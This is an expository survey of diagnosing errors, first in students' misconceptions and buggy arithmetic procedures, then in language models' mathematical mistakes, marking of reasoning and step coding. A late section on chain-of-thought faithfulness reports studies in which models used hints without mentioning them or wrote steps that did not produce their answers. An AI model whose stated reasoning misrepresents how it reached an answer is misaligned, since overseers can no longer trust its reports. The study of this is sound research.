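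Siddiq and colleagues compared their list with research on students and found considerable overlap. Students also confuse authentication with authorisation and think encryption solves every problem. Other errors on the list are uncommon in people, such as inventing a kind of attack that doesn't exist or confidently contradicting themselves. A test that used only students' misconceptions as distractors would miss these errors.

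The 51 patterns are better described as candidate misconceptions. On the harder tasks, most models answered only once at each of two randomness settings, so the researchers could not tell whether a model would repeat an error. They also did not write new items to test whether a model that had confused two ideas would confuse them elsewhere. Some entries are debatable. For example, the list includes treating division by zero as a security problem, but an attacker who can trigger a crash may be able to take a service offline. Siddiq and colleagues call the list a snapshot of the models they tested and did not set out to build a test from it.

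To turn such a list into an inventory, researchers would need to adapt Adams and Wieman's procedure. They would ask models each open-ended question many times and keep the wrong answers that recur. They would discard any that disappear when they reword the question or describe the picture in words. The rest could serve as distractors in new items, alongside students' misconceptions, so that the test could detect both kinds of error.

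The last step, the large trial, would be the hardest to reproduce. Thirty runs of one model don't count as 30 separate test-takers, and many models are closely related, so there may be too few independent ones for the usual statistics. Models also change much faster than people. Hestenes and colleagues point out that Galileo and even Newton held some of the misconceptions in their inventory, and students still held them more than three centuries later. By contrast, Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro less than four months after releasing it. A model might therefore be withdrawn before researchers could validate an inventory of its errors.

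It therefore makes sense to start from models' errors when diagnosing a particular model, and from students' errors when comparing models with people. In both cases, each entry on the list has to predict which answer the model will give to a new item. "Confuses authentication with authorisation" is too vague to predict this. Prediction is easier in mathematics, because researchers can write many misconceptions as exact procedures and calculate the wrong answer in advance.

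## Predicting the exact answer a faulty rule would give

A malrule is a misconception written as an exact procedure. It is easier to refute than a label such as "weak at borrowing" because it predicts an exact answer, and an answer with different digits counts against it.

### Bugs in a correct procedure

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton developed this approach in the 1970s with their system BUGGY. They thought that pupils are good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones. In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) describe a boy who, when a column added up to ten or more, wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. His teacher believed that he did arithmetic at random. In one word problem, a family had travelled 2,975 miles and had 1,828 to go. The boy correctly decided to add the distances, but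 answered 3,191 instead of 4,803. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

To find such errors by computer, Brown and colleagues divided the correct procedure into small steps, such as finding the difference between two digits or borrowing from the next column. They wrote faulty versions of these steps, which they called bugs. The program replaces correct steps with one or more bugs, works through the pupil's test, and records which bugs or combinations of bugs reproduce the pupil's answers.

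Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, lists nine of their subtraction bugs, including two that are easy to confuse. In one, the pupil subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. In the other, the pupil adds ten to the top digit when necessary but forgets to take one from the next column. These are the answers that each bug gives to three items:

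| Item | Correct | Smaller digit from larger | Borrowing without taking one away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 176 − 42 | 134 | 134 | 134 |
| 143 − 28 | 115 | 125 | 125 |
| 143 − 29 | 114 | 126 | 124 |

The first item needs no borrowing, so both bugs give the right answer. On 143 − 28, both give 125, because 8 − 3 and 13 − 8 are both 5. The two bugs give the same answer whenever the bottom digit is 5 more than the top one. Changing 28 to 29 makes their answers differ.

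Brown and Burton compared their list of bugs with the answers of 1,325 students to 15 subtraction problems. According to Schoenfeld, more than 20 percent of the answer sheets matched one of the bugs exactly, and another 20 percent matched one closely. The analysis also showed that 107 students who had scored 60 percent under ordinary marking could not borrow from zero and had missed all six problems that required it.

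BUGGY was also a game in which teachers diagnosed a simulated pupil. In one session, the pupil answered 17 + 5 with 13. The teachers tried 18 + 6 and 43 + 79, and decided that when a column's total had two digits, the pupil added them together, so that 12 became 3. To test this, the program asked them for the pupil's answer to 21 + 39. Their rule gives 51, but the pupil's answer was 15. All the answers fit a pupil who adds up every digit in the problem (1 + 7 + 5 = 13 and 2 + 1 + 3 + 9 = 15). The teachers' own problems could not distinguish the two rules, which both give 15 for 18 + 6 and 23 for 43 + 79.

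In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) accepted a bug only if it generated a pupil's answers to an entire test, digit for digit. They allowed for slips, which they treated as a separate kind of error. This standard is harder to apply when pupils change bugs during a test, which VanLehn (1987) calls bug migration in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*.

VanLehn explains that a pupil can lack one piece of knowledge and make up for it in different ways. The textbooks in the study introduced borrowing with two-column problems, where the next column to the left is also the leftmost column. A pupil who has seen only these problems may not know where to borrow from in 365 − 109. Borrowing from the next column gives the correct answer, 256. Borrowing from the leftmost column gives 166, and not taking one away from any column gives 266. VanLehn prints the test of a pupil who used all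 three methods on different problems, even though the pupil's gap in knowledge stayed the same.

### The decimal comparison test

A test can diagnose some misconceptions without any calculation. Steinle and Stacey, in *A Longitudinal Study of Students' Understanding of Decimal Notation*, gave students 30 pairs of decimals and asked them to circle the larger number in each. Some students think that a longer decimal is larger, often because they read the digits after the point as a whole number, so that 4.63 beats 4.8 because 63 is more than 8. Others think that a shorter decimal is larger. Some of them reason by analogy with fractions, where 1/3 is more than 1/4, or with negative numbers. Two pairs are enough to show the difference:

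| Student | 4.8 or 4.63 | 5.62 or 5.736 |
|---|---|---|
| Understands decimals | 4.8 | 5.736 |
| Thinks longer is larger | 4.63 (wrong) | 5.736 |
| Thinks shorter is larger | 4.8 | 5.62 (wrong) |

Students with either misconception get one of the two pairs right, so their total scores are the same. The full test has five pairs of each kind. In 72 percent of 3,531 tests from 1997, students got all ten pairs right, or all five of one kind and none of the other. Someone guessing would have a 3 in 1,024 chance of producing one of these three patterns.

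Students also keep these ideas for a long time. The University of Melbourne's *Using Decimal Comparison Tests* cites an experiment in which only 6 of 50 junior secondary students changed category over a year.

A perfect score does not prove understanding, since a student can get every pair right by following a rule. The test also misses some misconceptions. In another study, 13 percent of more than 500 trainee teachers said that 0 is larger than 0.6, and many of them made errors only on items involving zero. The standard test has no such items, so it would have classified them as experts. Some students read decimals backwards, taking 0.123 as 321 thousandths. Interviewers seem to meet this error often, but the test rarely detects it, and Steinle and Stacey suggest that this is because its format does not prompt the error.

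### Why a model might say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9

Several language models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The shorter number is larger, as with 4.8 and 4.63, so the error fits the rule that longer decimals are larger. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) includes an example in which Qwen2.5-7B compares 9.11 with 9.8. Both numbers begin with 9, and the model's answer treats .11 as greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8, as a student who reads decimals as whole numbers would.

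But 9.11 does come after 9.9 when they are software versions or dates in September. A model has seen many version numbers and dates in training, and a question that gives only the two numbers doesn't specify whether they are decimals, versions or dates. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) instead attributes the error to tokenization. It argues that a model often receives 9.11 as the pieces "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", and compares the last pieces, 11 and 9.

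Further items could help to decide between these explanations. They should use new numbers, in case a model remembers the answer to the original pair. In this table, each column gives the answer that one explanation predicts:

| Question | Correct | Whole-number reading | Version numbers | Dates, month first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is larger, 6.13 or 6.7? | 6.7 | 6.13 | 6.13 | 6.13 |
| Which is larger, 4.8 or 4.63? | 4.8 | 4.63 | 4.63 | 4.8, because no month has 63 days |
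| Which plank is longer, 6.13 metres or 6.7 metres? | 6.7 | 6.13 | 6.7, because planks have no versions | 6.7, because lengths are not dates |

The planks are the most useful item because they help distinguish two causes of error. A model that answers 6.13 to the bare question but 6.7 for the planks has probably misread the context, while one that answers 6.13 both times has trouble with decimals. A tester should also include pairs like 5.62 and 5.736, to catch a model that always picks the shorter number. Each pair should be given in both orders, because *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that OLMo-2 was slightly more likely to choose whichever number came second.

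Tokenization is harder to separate from whole-number reading, because both predict an error on all three items. But tokenization cannot be the whole explanation. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11. The model was wrong every time in its chat format and right every time in a simple question format, even though the numbers were the same in both.

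This result is also evidence against the kind of misconception students have, since a student usually stays in the same category for a whole year and this model's answer depended on the layout of the prompt. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* gives another reason to doubt that models have such misconceptions. Models' stated comparisons got worse as the numbers became longer, but a simple classifier could still identify the larger number from their internal activations. The models therefore had information about size that they failed to use in their answers, and a student who believes that 0.11 is more than 0.8 presumably lacks that information.

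These experiments help explain the error, but they mostly used small models from 2024, so they do not show how often the best current models make it.

### Predicting a student's next mistake

Chen and colleagues used their 101 malrules to test whether models can predict students' errors. A model is given a student's wrong answer to one problem and must predict the same student's answer to another. For example, a student evaluates √(*x*² + 25) at *x* = 8 and answers 13, apparently by taking the root of each term and adding 8 and 5. The second problem is to find how far someone is from the start after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north. The correct answer is √73, or about 8.5, but a student using the same rule would answer 11.

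The library contains 498 problem templates, so the new problem can use the same template as the first or a different one. Nine open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters took the test. These are their average scores:

| Task | Student's answer only | With the student's steps |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next answer, same template | 56.1% | 64.6% |
| Predict the next answer, different template | 40.5% | 46.5% |

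The models solved 65.7 percent of the problems correctly. When they had to apply a misconception described in words, they gave the expected wrong answer only 32.3 percent of the time. Seeing the student's steps improved prediction across templates by 3 to 14 points for eight of the nine models, while Qwen3-4B fell from 39.1 to 34.6 percent.

Chen and colleagues conclude that skill at mathematics does not transfer to modelling students. The gap between 66 and 40 percent is hard to interpret, though, because one wrong answer often fits several malrules. In one of their examples, a student could get 45 for 561 − 526 either by borrowing without taking one from the next column or by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. On another of their problems, 408 − 384, the first error gives 124 and the second gives 184. The answer 45 alone does not determine which of these to predict,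 so even a perfect predictor would score below 100 percent. The steps remove this ambiguity, which may be partly why they help.

Models scored low even when the prompt described the misconception, so ambiguity cannot explain those scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that models struggle to turn a description into an exact procedure, and that their training encourages them to correct mistakes rather than imitate them.

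The solving scores are also suspiciously similar. Qwen3-4B, one of the smallest models, solved 67.3 percent of the problems, while gpt-oss-120b, about thirty times larger, solved 65.0 percent. One would expect the larger model to do clearly better on school mathematics, so unclear problems or overly strict automatic marking may have held down all the scores.

Predicting a mistake is different from making it. An experienced teacher can predict that a pupil will answer 2/5 to 1/2 + 1/3 without ever making that mistake, and a pupil who makes it may have no idea what a classmate will answer. A low prediction score therefore doesn't mean that a model reasons badly about mathematics, and a high score doesn't mean that it shares the students' misconceptions.

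The same applies to most other research on models and student errors. Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational ASSIST*, asked four models to predict whether students would answer questions correctly. Always predicting "correct" would be right 51.3 percent of the time, and the best model did only five points better. Llama-3.3-70B usually predicted "correct", so it identified 85.4 percent of the answers that students got right but only 12.6 percent of those they got wrong. The models did better at picking the wrong option that students choose most often, with accuracy of up to 47.9 percent, about 12 points above chance. They did worse than chance at picking the wrong option that students choose least often.

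An earlier collection called MalAlgoQA gives the faulty reasoning behind each wrong answer to about 800 questions. Models were much worse at identifying this faulty reasoning than correct reasoning. Four AI systems from late 2025 also misjudged difficulty, consistently rating as easy some fraction problems that many students found hard, including one that only 34 percent of 770 Indonesian undergraduates answered correctly. All these studies concern what models know about students, which matters for tutoring, but they are weak evidence about how the models themselves solve problems.

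### Fitting malrules to a model's own errors

We would learn more about models by using BUGGY's original method, which is to start from a model's own wrong answers and look for the faulty procedure that produces them. Researchers have hardly tried this. The closest example is *SemVerBench* (2026), which tests whether models know which versions of a program satisfy a constraint and traces their recurring errors to three misread rules. In Cargo, a tool for the programming language Rust, the constraint ">1" means version 2.0.0 or later. Models often read it as "later than 1.0.0" and so wrongly accept version 1.0.5. GPT-5.1 failed all 26 items of another kind, such as whether version 2 matches the pattern 2.0.*, although it handled the usual form of these patterns correctly.

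These descriptions are precise enough to predict answers to new items. Stating the correct rule in the prompt fixed all three kinds of error. The models could evidently follow the rules when given them, so the errors probably came from wrong or missing knowledge of the rules rather than careless application.

For mathematics, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Collect the model's recurring wrong answers to open-ended questions, as for an inventory of its errors.
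2. Run every malrule in a library on the same questions, and keep those that reproduce the wrong answers.
3. Write new items on which the remaining malrules disagree with each other and with the correct procedure, along with some on which they give the right answer.
4. Write down what each malrule predicts before giving the new items to the model.
5. Accept a malrule only if it predicts the model's right answers as well as its wrong ones.

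*Learning to Make MISTAKEs* offers a useful check for testers who have only a verbal description of a misconception. One model guesses the misconception behind a wrong answer, and another answers the question as a student with that misconception would. If the second model gives the same wrong answer, the description is probably specific enough. Suppose a student says the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 is 17, when it is 27. The description "believes the range is the largest number in the list" predicts 17. "Does not subtract the smallest number from the largest" is also true of the student, but it fits many wrong answers and doesn't predict any particular one.

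The main danger is finding a malrule that fits by accident. If a tester tries *K* malrules on *n* errors, and each malrule has a chance *q* of matching any one error by luck, then

expected number of accidental fits = *K* × *q*ⁿ

Suppose that *q* is 10 percent and that matches are independent. The table compares a search through the 101 malrules with one that also tries every pair of them, since pupils can have two bugs at once:

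| Errors to match | 101 single malrules | 5,151 single malrules and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 515 |
| 2 | 1 | 52 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

One or two matching errors are therefore almost no evidence, while four or five would be good evidence. More are needed when there are only two possible answers, as in comparing decimals, because a malrule will match about half of the answers by chance. With 101 malrules, it would take 11 matching answers to bring the expected number of accidental fits down to 0.05.

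Collecting the errors takes longer than checking them. A model that gets 2 percent of items wrong will make only about four errors in 200 items. The tester can save time by using items that trigger the suspected malrule, such as subtractions that require borrowing, and by testing weaker models.

Models also rarely repeat an error every time, so Brown and VanLehn's strict standard would reject nearly every malrule. A looser standard can still work if there are enough errors. If each malrule has a 10 percent chance of matching any given error by luck, the probability that any of 101 malrules would match at least 12 of 20 errors by luck is less than one in 100,000. With only three errors, about three of the 101 would match at least two by luck.

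The 10 percent is only an assumption, and for arithmetic it may be much too low. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found that about 80 percent of Llama 3 8B's errors in adding several numbers were in a single digit, so most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. A pupil who forgets to carry is also off by exactly 10 or 100, so a slip in one digit can look like this bug. To tell them apart, a tester can check whether the errors occur only in sums that require carrying, and whether the answers are always too small.

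Errors can depend on the format, so a tester should fit malrules separately for each format and claim only that a model follows a malrule under those conditions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers about 9.8 and 9.11 were completely consistent within each format, but pooling the two sets would make it look as if the model were guessing. Given bug migration, a tester could also check whether a model's different wrong answers all come from the same missing step.

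The biggest limitation may be that language models have no library of known bugs like the one for students. VanLehn reports that researchers found 76 subtraction bugs in the work of thousands of students, and that by 1980 new ones were becoming rare. Widening the search to include procedures that no student would use makes it more likely that one will match a model's answers by chance. Brown and VanLehn could exclude "star-bugs", procedures so absurd that experts agreed no student would follow them, but no one yet knows which procedures are absurd for a language model.

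## Marking the reasoning as well as the answer

A tester needs several wrong answers to identify a malrule, and a solver that is usually right gives few. If the tester also asks for the reason behind each answer, a single item can reveal a faulty method, even when the answer is right.

### Items that ask for a reason

Science educators have used this idea since the 1980s in two-tier tests. Treagust's *Diagnostic assessment in science as a means to improving teaching* describes how they work. The first tier is an ordinary question with two to four options. The second usually offers four possible reasons for the answer. One is correct, and the others come from students' explanations in interviews and written tests. Students get the mark only if they choose the right answer and the right reason.

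In one test item, 14- to 16-year-olds read that the compound of magnesium and oxygen can line furnace walls because it resists heat. They mark this true or false and then choose a reason. The statement is true because strong ionic forces hold the solid together. A student who answers "true" but chooses strong covalent bonds as the reason misunderstands the substance, and a true-or-false question alone would not reveal this. Asking for a reason also lowers the chance of guessing correctly from 1 in 2 to 1 in 8.

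The closest counterpart for language models comes from Boye and Moëll (2025), in *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures*. They gave eight models 50 word problems, most of them newly written, that require only high-school mathematics. The models wrote their own solutions instead of choosing reasons from a list. Boye, an experienced teacher, then marked the answers and the solutions separately. Added up over all eight models, the results fall into the four outcomes of a two-tier item:

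| Answer | Reasoning | Usual interpretation | Responses out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Understanding | 190 |
| Right | Wrong | Luck, memory or a faulty method that happens to work | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | A slip | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | A misconception or missing knowledge | 183 |

An ordinary test would not separate the first two rows, but one in ten of the right answers (21 of 211) had a wrong solution. The most such cases came from a problem about whether the numbers 1 to 12 can be placed on the edges of a cube so that the four edges of every face have the same sum. Each edge belongs to two faces, so the six sums add up to 2 × 78 = 156, and each would have to be 26. Several models correctly concluded that the arrangement is possible, but they based this on 156 being divisible by 6, which doesn't prove it. Only o3-mini gave a complete solution.

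Giving solvers a list of reasons to choose from would make marking easier, but it would let them pick a reason they could not have produced. Chu et al. (2018), in *Two-tier multiple-choice questions for heat and temperature concepts*, discuss a critique by Griffard and Wandersee, who suspected that one two-tier test measured test-taking skill more than knowledge. This is a greater worry with language models, because Balepur and colleagues found that models can often pick the right option without seeing the question.

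A gap between the two tiers is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult each one is. In *Is it harder to know or to reason?*, Fulmer, Chu and colleagues (2015) analysed a test on light taken by 2,382 secondary students in Korea and Singapore, and a test of scientific reasoning taken by 582 American undergraduates. The reasons were harder than the answers on the light test, but there was no consistent pattern on the scientific reasoning test. When both tiers are wrong, the solver may have a misconception or may not know the material, and *Evaluating item difficulty patterns for assessing student misconceptions in science* notes that two-tier tests cannot single out mistakes due to a lack of knowledge.

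### Right answers to competition problems

Right answers to competition problems more often come with unsound solutions, because solvers can often guess these answers by trying simple cases. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding every function *f* with *f*(*x*² − *y*²) = *xf*(*x*) − *yf*(*y*). A model tries *f*(*x*) = *kx*, checks that it works, and gives it as the answer without showing that no other functions work.

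Seven evaluators, all former olympiad medallists or trained to doctoral level, marked the models' solutions to olympiad problems. The best model, o3-mini, gave a fully correct solution for 14.3 percent of its right answers. The percentages may be based on very few answers, since 2 out of 14 would give 14.3 percent and 1 out of 8 would give o1's 12.5 percent. The most common fault in four of the five models was inventing facts, such as theorems that don't exist.

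Other studies from 2025 found smaller gaps. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), models gave 117 right answers to 146 olympiad problems, and human checkers found sound reasoning behind 49.6 percent of those answers. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) found that requiring a valid proof as well as a correct final answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8 percent and o3's by almost 30 percent.

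These figures probably overstate how often the models' methods were unsound. A marker rejects a proof with a serious gap, but the solver may have found the answer by a good method and only failed to justify it. For example, a pupil may spot a pattern, check it on several cases and then rely on it. The pupil has not proved that the pattern holds, but has not followed a misconception either.

Stronger models still make conceptual errors. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) have mathematicians mark models' solutions to 77 research-level problems in *IMProofBench*, and have kept adding new models. GPT-5.4 fully solved an estimated 49 percent of the problems. But across all models, the markers found fundamental misunderstandings of mathematical concepts in 10 percent of solutions.

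How far to trust such judgements depends on what the markers have to decide. Dekoninck and colleagues had two people mark about a tenth of their proofs as correct or incorrect, and they agreed 90.4 percent of the time. If each marker independently errs with probability *p*, then

(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904

which gives an error rate of about 5 percent. The markers of Schmitt and colleagues graded progress from 0 to 3 and gave exactly the same grade 56.2 percent of the time. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether a solution contained a particular type of error, agreement ranged from 66.7 to 93.7 percent. So markers can judge fairly reliably whether a proof is correct, but their judgements of what kind of error it contains are less certain.

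### Coding each step

To find where a solution goes wrong, a marker can divide it into steps and classify each one. Zhang and Graf (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, did this for four models on three kinds of problem. They wrote an item model for each kind, generated ten problems from each, and gave every problem to every model three times. These are the numbers of right answers out of 30:

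| Task | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two five-digit numbers | 2 | 28 | 4 | 30 |
| Find two two-digit numbers from their sum and product | 25 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Find positive whole numbers that satisfy an equation such as 2*x*³ = 3*y*² | 8 | 21 | 20 | 25 |

The equation in the last row has the solution *x* = 2 × 3 = 6 and *y* = 2² × 3 = 12, which makes both sides 432. The examples below are invented to show how the four codes would apply to it:

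| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural error | A slip in copying, arithmetic or algebra | *y* = 2² × 3 = 14 |
| Conditionally correct | Correct if one accepts the earlier steps | After that slip, 3*y*² = 3 × 14² = 588 |
| Conceptual error | A misunderstanding of the problem or a principle, or an invalid inference | "2 and 3 have no common factor, so there is no solution" |
| Impasse | The solver cannot continue | The solver writes both sides as products of primes and stops |

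Coding steps as conditionally correct prevents a single slip from counting as an error in every later line.

Procedural errors were the most frequent and lowered scores the most. Conceptual errors were less common, but there is little to misunderstand in long multiplication, so the choice of tasks favoured this result. In *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Parupudi (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to classify the errors in 151 wrong answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo to grade-school word problems. The first error was in reasoning in half of the solutions and in calculation in a third.

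The number of conceptual errors also depends on how they are defined. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) counts only 32 errors in knowledge of mathematical concepts, against 185 in understanding the problem and 230 in logic and reasoning. Under Zhang and Graf's definition, most of the errors in all three groups would count as conceptual.

Another experiment suggests that few of these errors were stable misconceptions. When two agents discussed each problem before answering, GPT-4o's score on multiplication rose from 2 to 14, and DeepSeek-V3's score on the equations rose from 21 to 30. DeepSeek-V3 had made conceptual errors on the equations when working alone. If these had come from a stable misconception, discussion would probably not have removed every error.

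The model o1 did most of the coding, so the results depend on how well it can judge a step. To check this, an expert reviewed the codes that GPT-4o and o1 had given to 70 steps. Zhang and Graf measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

where *A* is the share of steps on which the coders agree and *C* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders each call 90 percent of steps correct and the rest wrong. They would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of steps by chance, so 91 percent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.5. GPT-4o reached 0.37 and o1 reached 0.74.

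Even the higher figure only weakly supports the error counts. The expert looked at the AI's codes instead of coding the steps independently, which makes agreement more likely. All 70 steps came from multiplication problems, so the check provides little evidence of how well o1 recognises conceptual errors.

The coding also missed some errors. o1 gave five wrong answers to the equations, but none of its steps were coded as clear errors. Zhang and Graf suggest that predicting tokens leads to subtle numerical inaccuracies. But if an answer is wrong, either a step is wrong or the answer doesn't follow from the steps, and the coding should have recorded which. o1 was also coding its own work here. *ProofGrader*, an AI marker built on o3, similarly made the most errors on o3's own solutions, according to *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025). It also tended to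 give too much credit to proofs that had the expected sections and lemmas but lacked a key argument.

### Thinking aloud

Error codes show what went wrong in a solution but not how the solver went about it. To study that, researchers use think-aloud protocols, which are records of what people say as they work on a problem. Alan Schoenfeld recorded hundreds of hours of students working on unfamiliar mathematics problems and divided their work into episodes. He concluded that success depends less on how much people know than on how they manage it, for instance whether they notice that an approach is failing. He originally used six kinds of episode and later added monitoring:

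| Episode | What the solver does |
|---|---|
| Read | Reads or restates the problem |
| Analyse | Works out relationships or recalls relevant theory |
| Plan | Decides what to do next |
| Implement | Carries out the plan, for example by calculating |
| Explore | Tries out ideas or guesses |
| Verify | Checks a result |
| Monitor | Comments on progress, as in "But wait, hold on" |

A reasoning model's chain of thought looks much like a think-aloud protocol, so *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied Schoenfeld's categories to DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 38 problems from the SAT, an American college admission test. Three trained annotators coded 3,087 sentences. They also gave each of the 915 paragraphs a broader label, because a model may plan and calculate while it is checking an earlier result.

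The researchers then tested whether AI could assign the codes. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human codes on 80.5 percent of the sentences they set aside for this test, with a kappa of 0.76. On the full set, it agreed 68.1 percent of the time when given the annotators' guidebook and some examples, and 59.5 percent without them, so the categories are not obvious from their names.

In DeepSeek-R1's solutions, analysis often followed reading, and calculation often followed planning. The researchers see this as strong alignment with human behaviour, but almost any orderly solution follows that order. Comparing the solutions with coded transcripts of people solving the same problems would provide better evidence.

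A larger study by some of the same researchers compared 15 models on 100 olympiad-level problems. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, added a category for stating the final answer and had GPT-5 code all 410,991 sentences. On 7,067 sentences that people had also coded, GPT-5 agreed with them 86 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.83. These are the shares of text that some of the models spent on four of the episodes:

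| Text coded | Analyse | Implement | Explore | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 26% | 37% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 13% | 66% | 1% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | 36% | 9% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1's smallest distilled version | 27% | 34% | 13% | 11% |
| o3-mini, final response only | 32% | 35% | 1% | 5% |

Qwen3-32B gives the fairest comparison because the same model can run with reasoning on or off. It mostly calculated with reasoning off, but spent far more of its text trying and checking ideas with reasoning on. o3-mini is also a reasoning model, but it hardly seems to explore because OpenAI does not show its chain of thought. Only its final response could be coded, and that leaves out any exploration that came before it.

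The profiles don't measure ability, either. DeepSeek-R1's smallest distilled version, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on the larger model's output, has nearly the same profile as the larger model. A model can apparently learn the form of careful work without the same skill. More checking also doesn't always mean more care where it is needed. Qwen3-32B spent 56 percent of its text on verification for easy word problems and 11 percent for the olympiad problems.

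Li, Fan and colleagues also looked for patterns that distinguish right answers from wrong ones in 500 solutions by five reasoning models. A model was more likely to answer correctly when it followed exploration with monitoring or analysis, and less likely when it spent a large share of its text exploring or went straight from exploring to checking or answering.

This fits Schoenfeld's view that good solvers keep track of whether an idea is working, but it doesn't show that monitoring causes success. Hard problems probably lead to both more exploration and more wrong answers, and the analysis did not control for difficulty. It also used 75 features to predict 500 outcomes, so the importance of any one feature is uncertain. Researchers could test for causation by prompting a model to reassess each idea before continuing and seeing whether it solves more problems from the same set than it does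 without the prompt.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

All this coding treats the text as a record of how the model worked. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes validity from faithfulness. A chain of thought is valid if its steps are correct and consistent with one another and the conclusion. It is faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on. A faithful chain can contain mistakes, and a model can write a valid chain to justify an answer it reached in another way.

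Sometimes a model's written solution shows that the steps did not produce the answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a model that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get *x* = −827, and in the next line writes the correct answer, *x* = 73. The model may have remembered the answer or worked it out without writing down the steps.

Most unfaithful reasoning is harder to notice. Researchers can test for it by putting a hint to the answer in the prompt and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models mentioned the hint in only 1 to 20 percent of the cases where they used it. It also cites Young's 2026 comparison of 12 open models, in which the models' faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent and depended more on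 training method than on model size.

A model's written steps may have affected its answer even if they leave out a hint. Nwadike and colleagues report Zaman and Srivastava's objection that many tests require a chain of thought to mention every influence on the answer. A pupil who glances at a neighbour's answer and then works through the problem may leave the glance out of the working, but the working may still have helped. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure faithfulness and try to improve it, rather than assume it or dismiss written reasoning because it is imperfect.

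There are also theoretical reasons to expect written steps to matter on hard problems. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and some problems need more sequential computation than that allows. Writing intermediate results lets the model continue the computation. It may not need them on an easy problem, which a tester can check by asking for the answer alone. If the model is just as accurate, the steps were probably unnecessary.

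A more direct test is to change a step and let the model continue. When Sophia peels and sautés 60 onions, the correct working is 6 + 3 × 5 = 21 minutes. If the tester changes the 6 to an 8, a model that relies on the written number should answer 23. If it answers 21 without comment, the answer probably didn't come from the written step. If it points out the mistake and then answers 21, it has read the step and corrected it, so the tester should count corrected answers separately.

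*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes an experiment of this kind in which altering steps stopped having any effect after about 70 to 85 percent of the chain. The remaining steps may have served no purpose, or the model may have been using them to check an answer it already had. Li, Fan and colleagues found that models do more of their checking towards the end. A person checking a problem they had already solved would also be hard to influence.

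Some training methods can weaken the connection between a model's steps and its answer. The same paper cites a finding that rewarding models only for correct answers during training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stayed the same.

### How a model does a single sum

Even if a model relies on every line it writes, it still has to produce each line somehow. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, including Llama 3 8B, complete arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68 without writing any steps. To identify which parts of the network mattered, they replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how much this changed the answer.

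In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to account for most of the correct answers. Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made answers in that range more likely. Others responded to different patterns, and together they favoured the answer 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the model neither followed a general procedure nor recalled memorised answers.

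Such a collection can still give correct answers over a range of sums, but its errors may look nothing like those of a pupil who subtracts column by column. *The Lookahead Limitation* later described a related shortcut in addition, where models looked only one digit ahead for a carry. A 2026 account cited in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* extends the question to written reasoning and finds that a reasoning process and a retrieval process compete to produce the answer. In distilled models, retrieval usually produces the answer, and the chain of thought then justifies it.

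The experiments with bare sums tested models from 2024 or earlier without chains of thought, so they don't show that written reasoning is unfaithful. A current model can write out a long subtraction column by column, which makes the overall procedure visible. But if a model like Llama 3 8B answered 226 − 68 immediately and then explained that it had borrowed from the tens, the explanation would be mathematically correct but probably wouldn't describe how the model got its answer.

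### What a coded solution can establish

Coding can establish that a stated argument is invalid, whatever happened inside the model. For example, anyone can check that divisibility by 6 doesn't prove that the cube can be numbered. This is enough to refuse credit for the solution and to warn a pupil who might learn from it.

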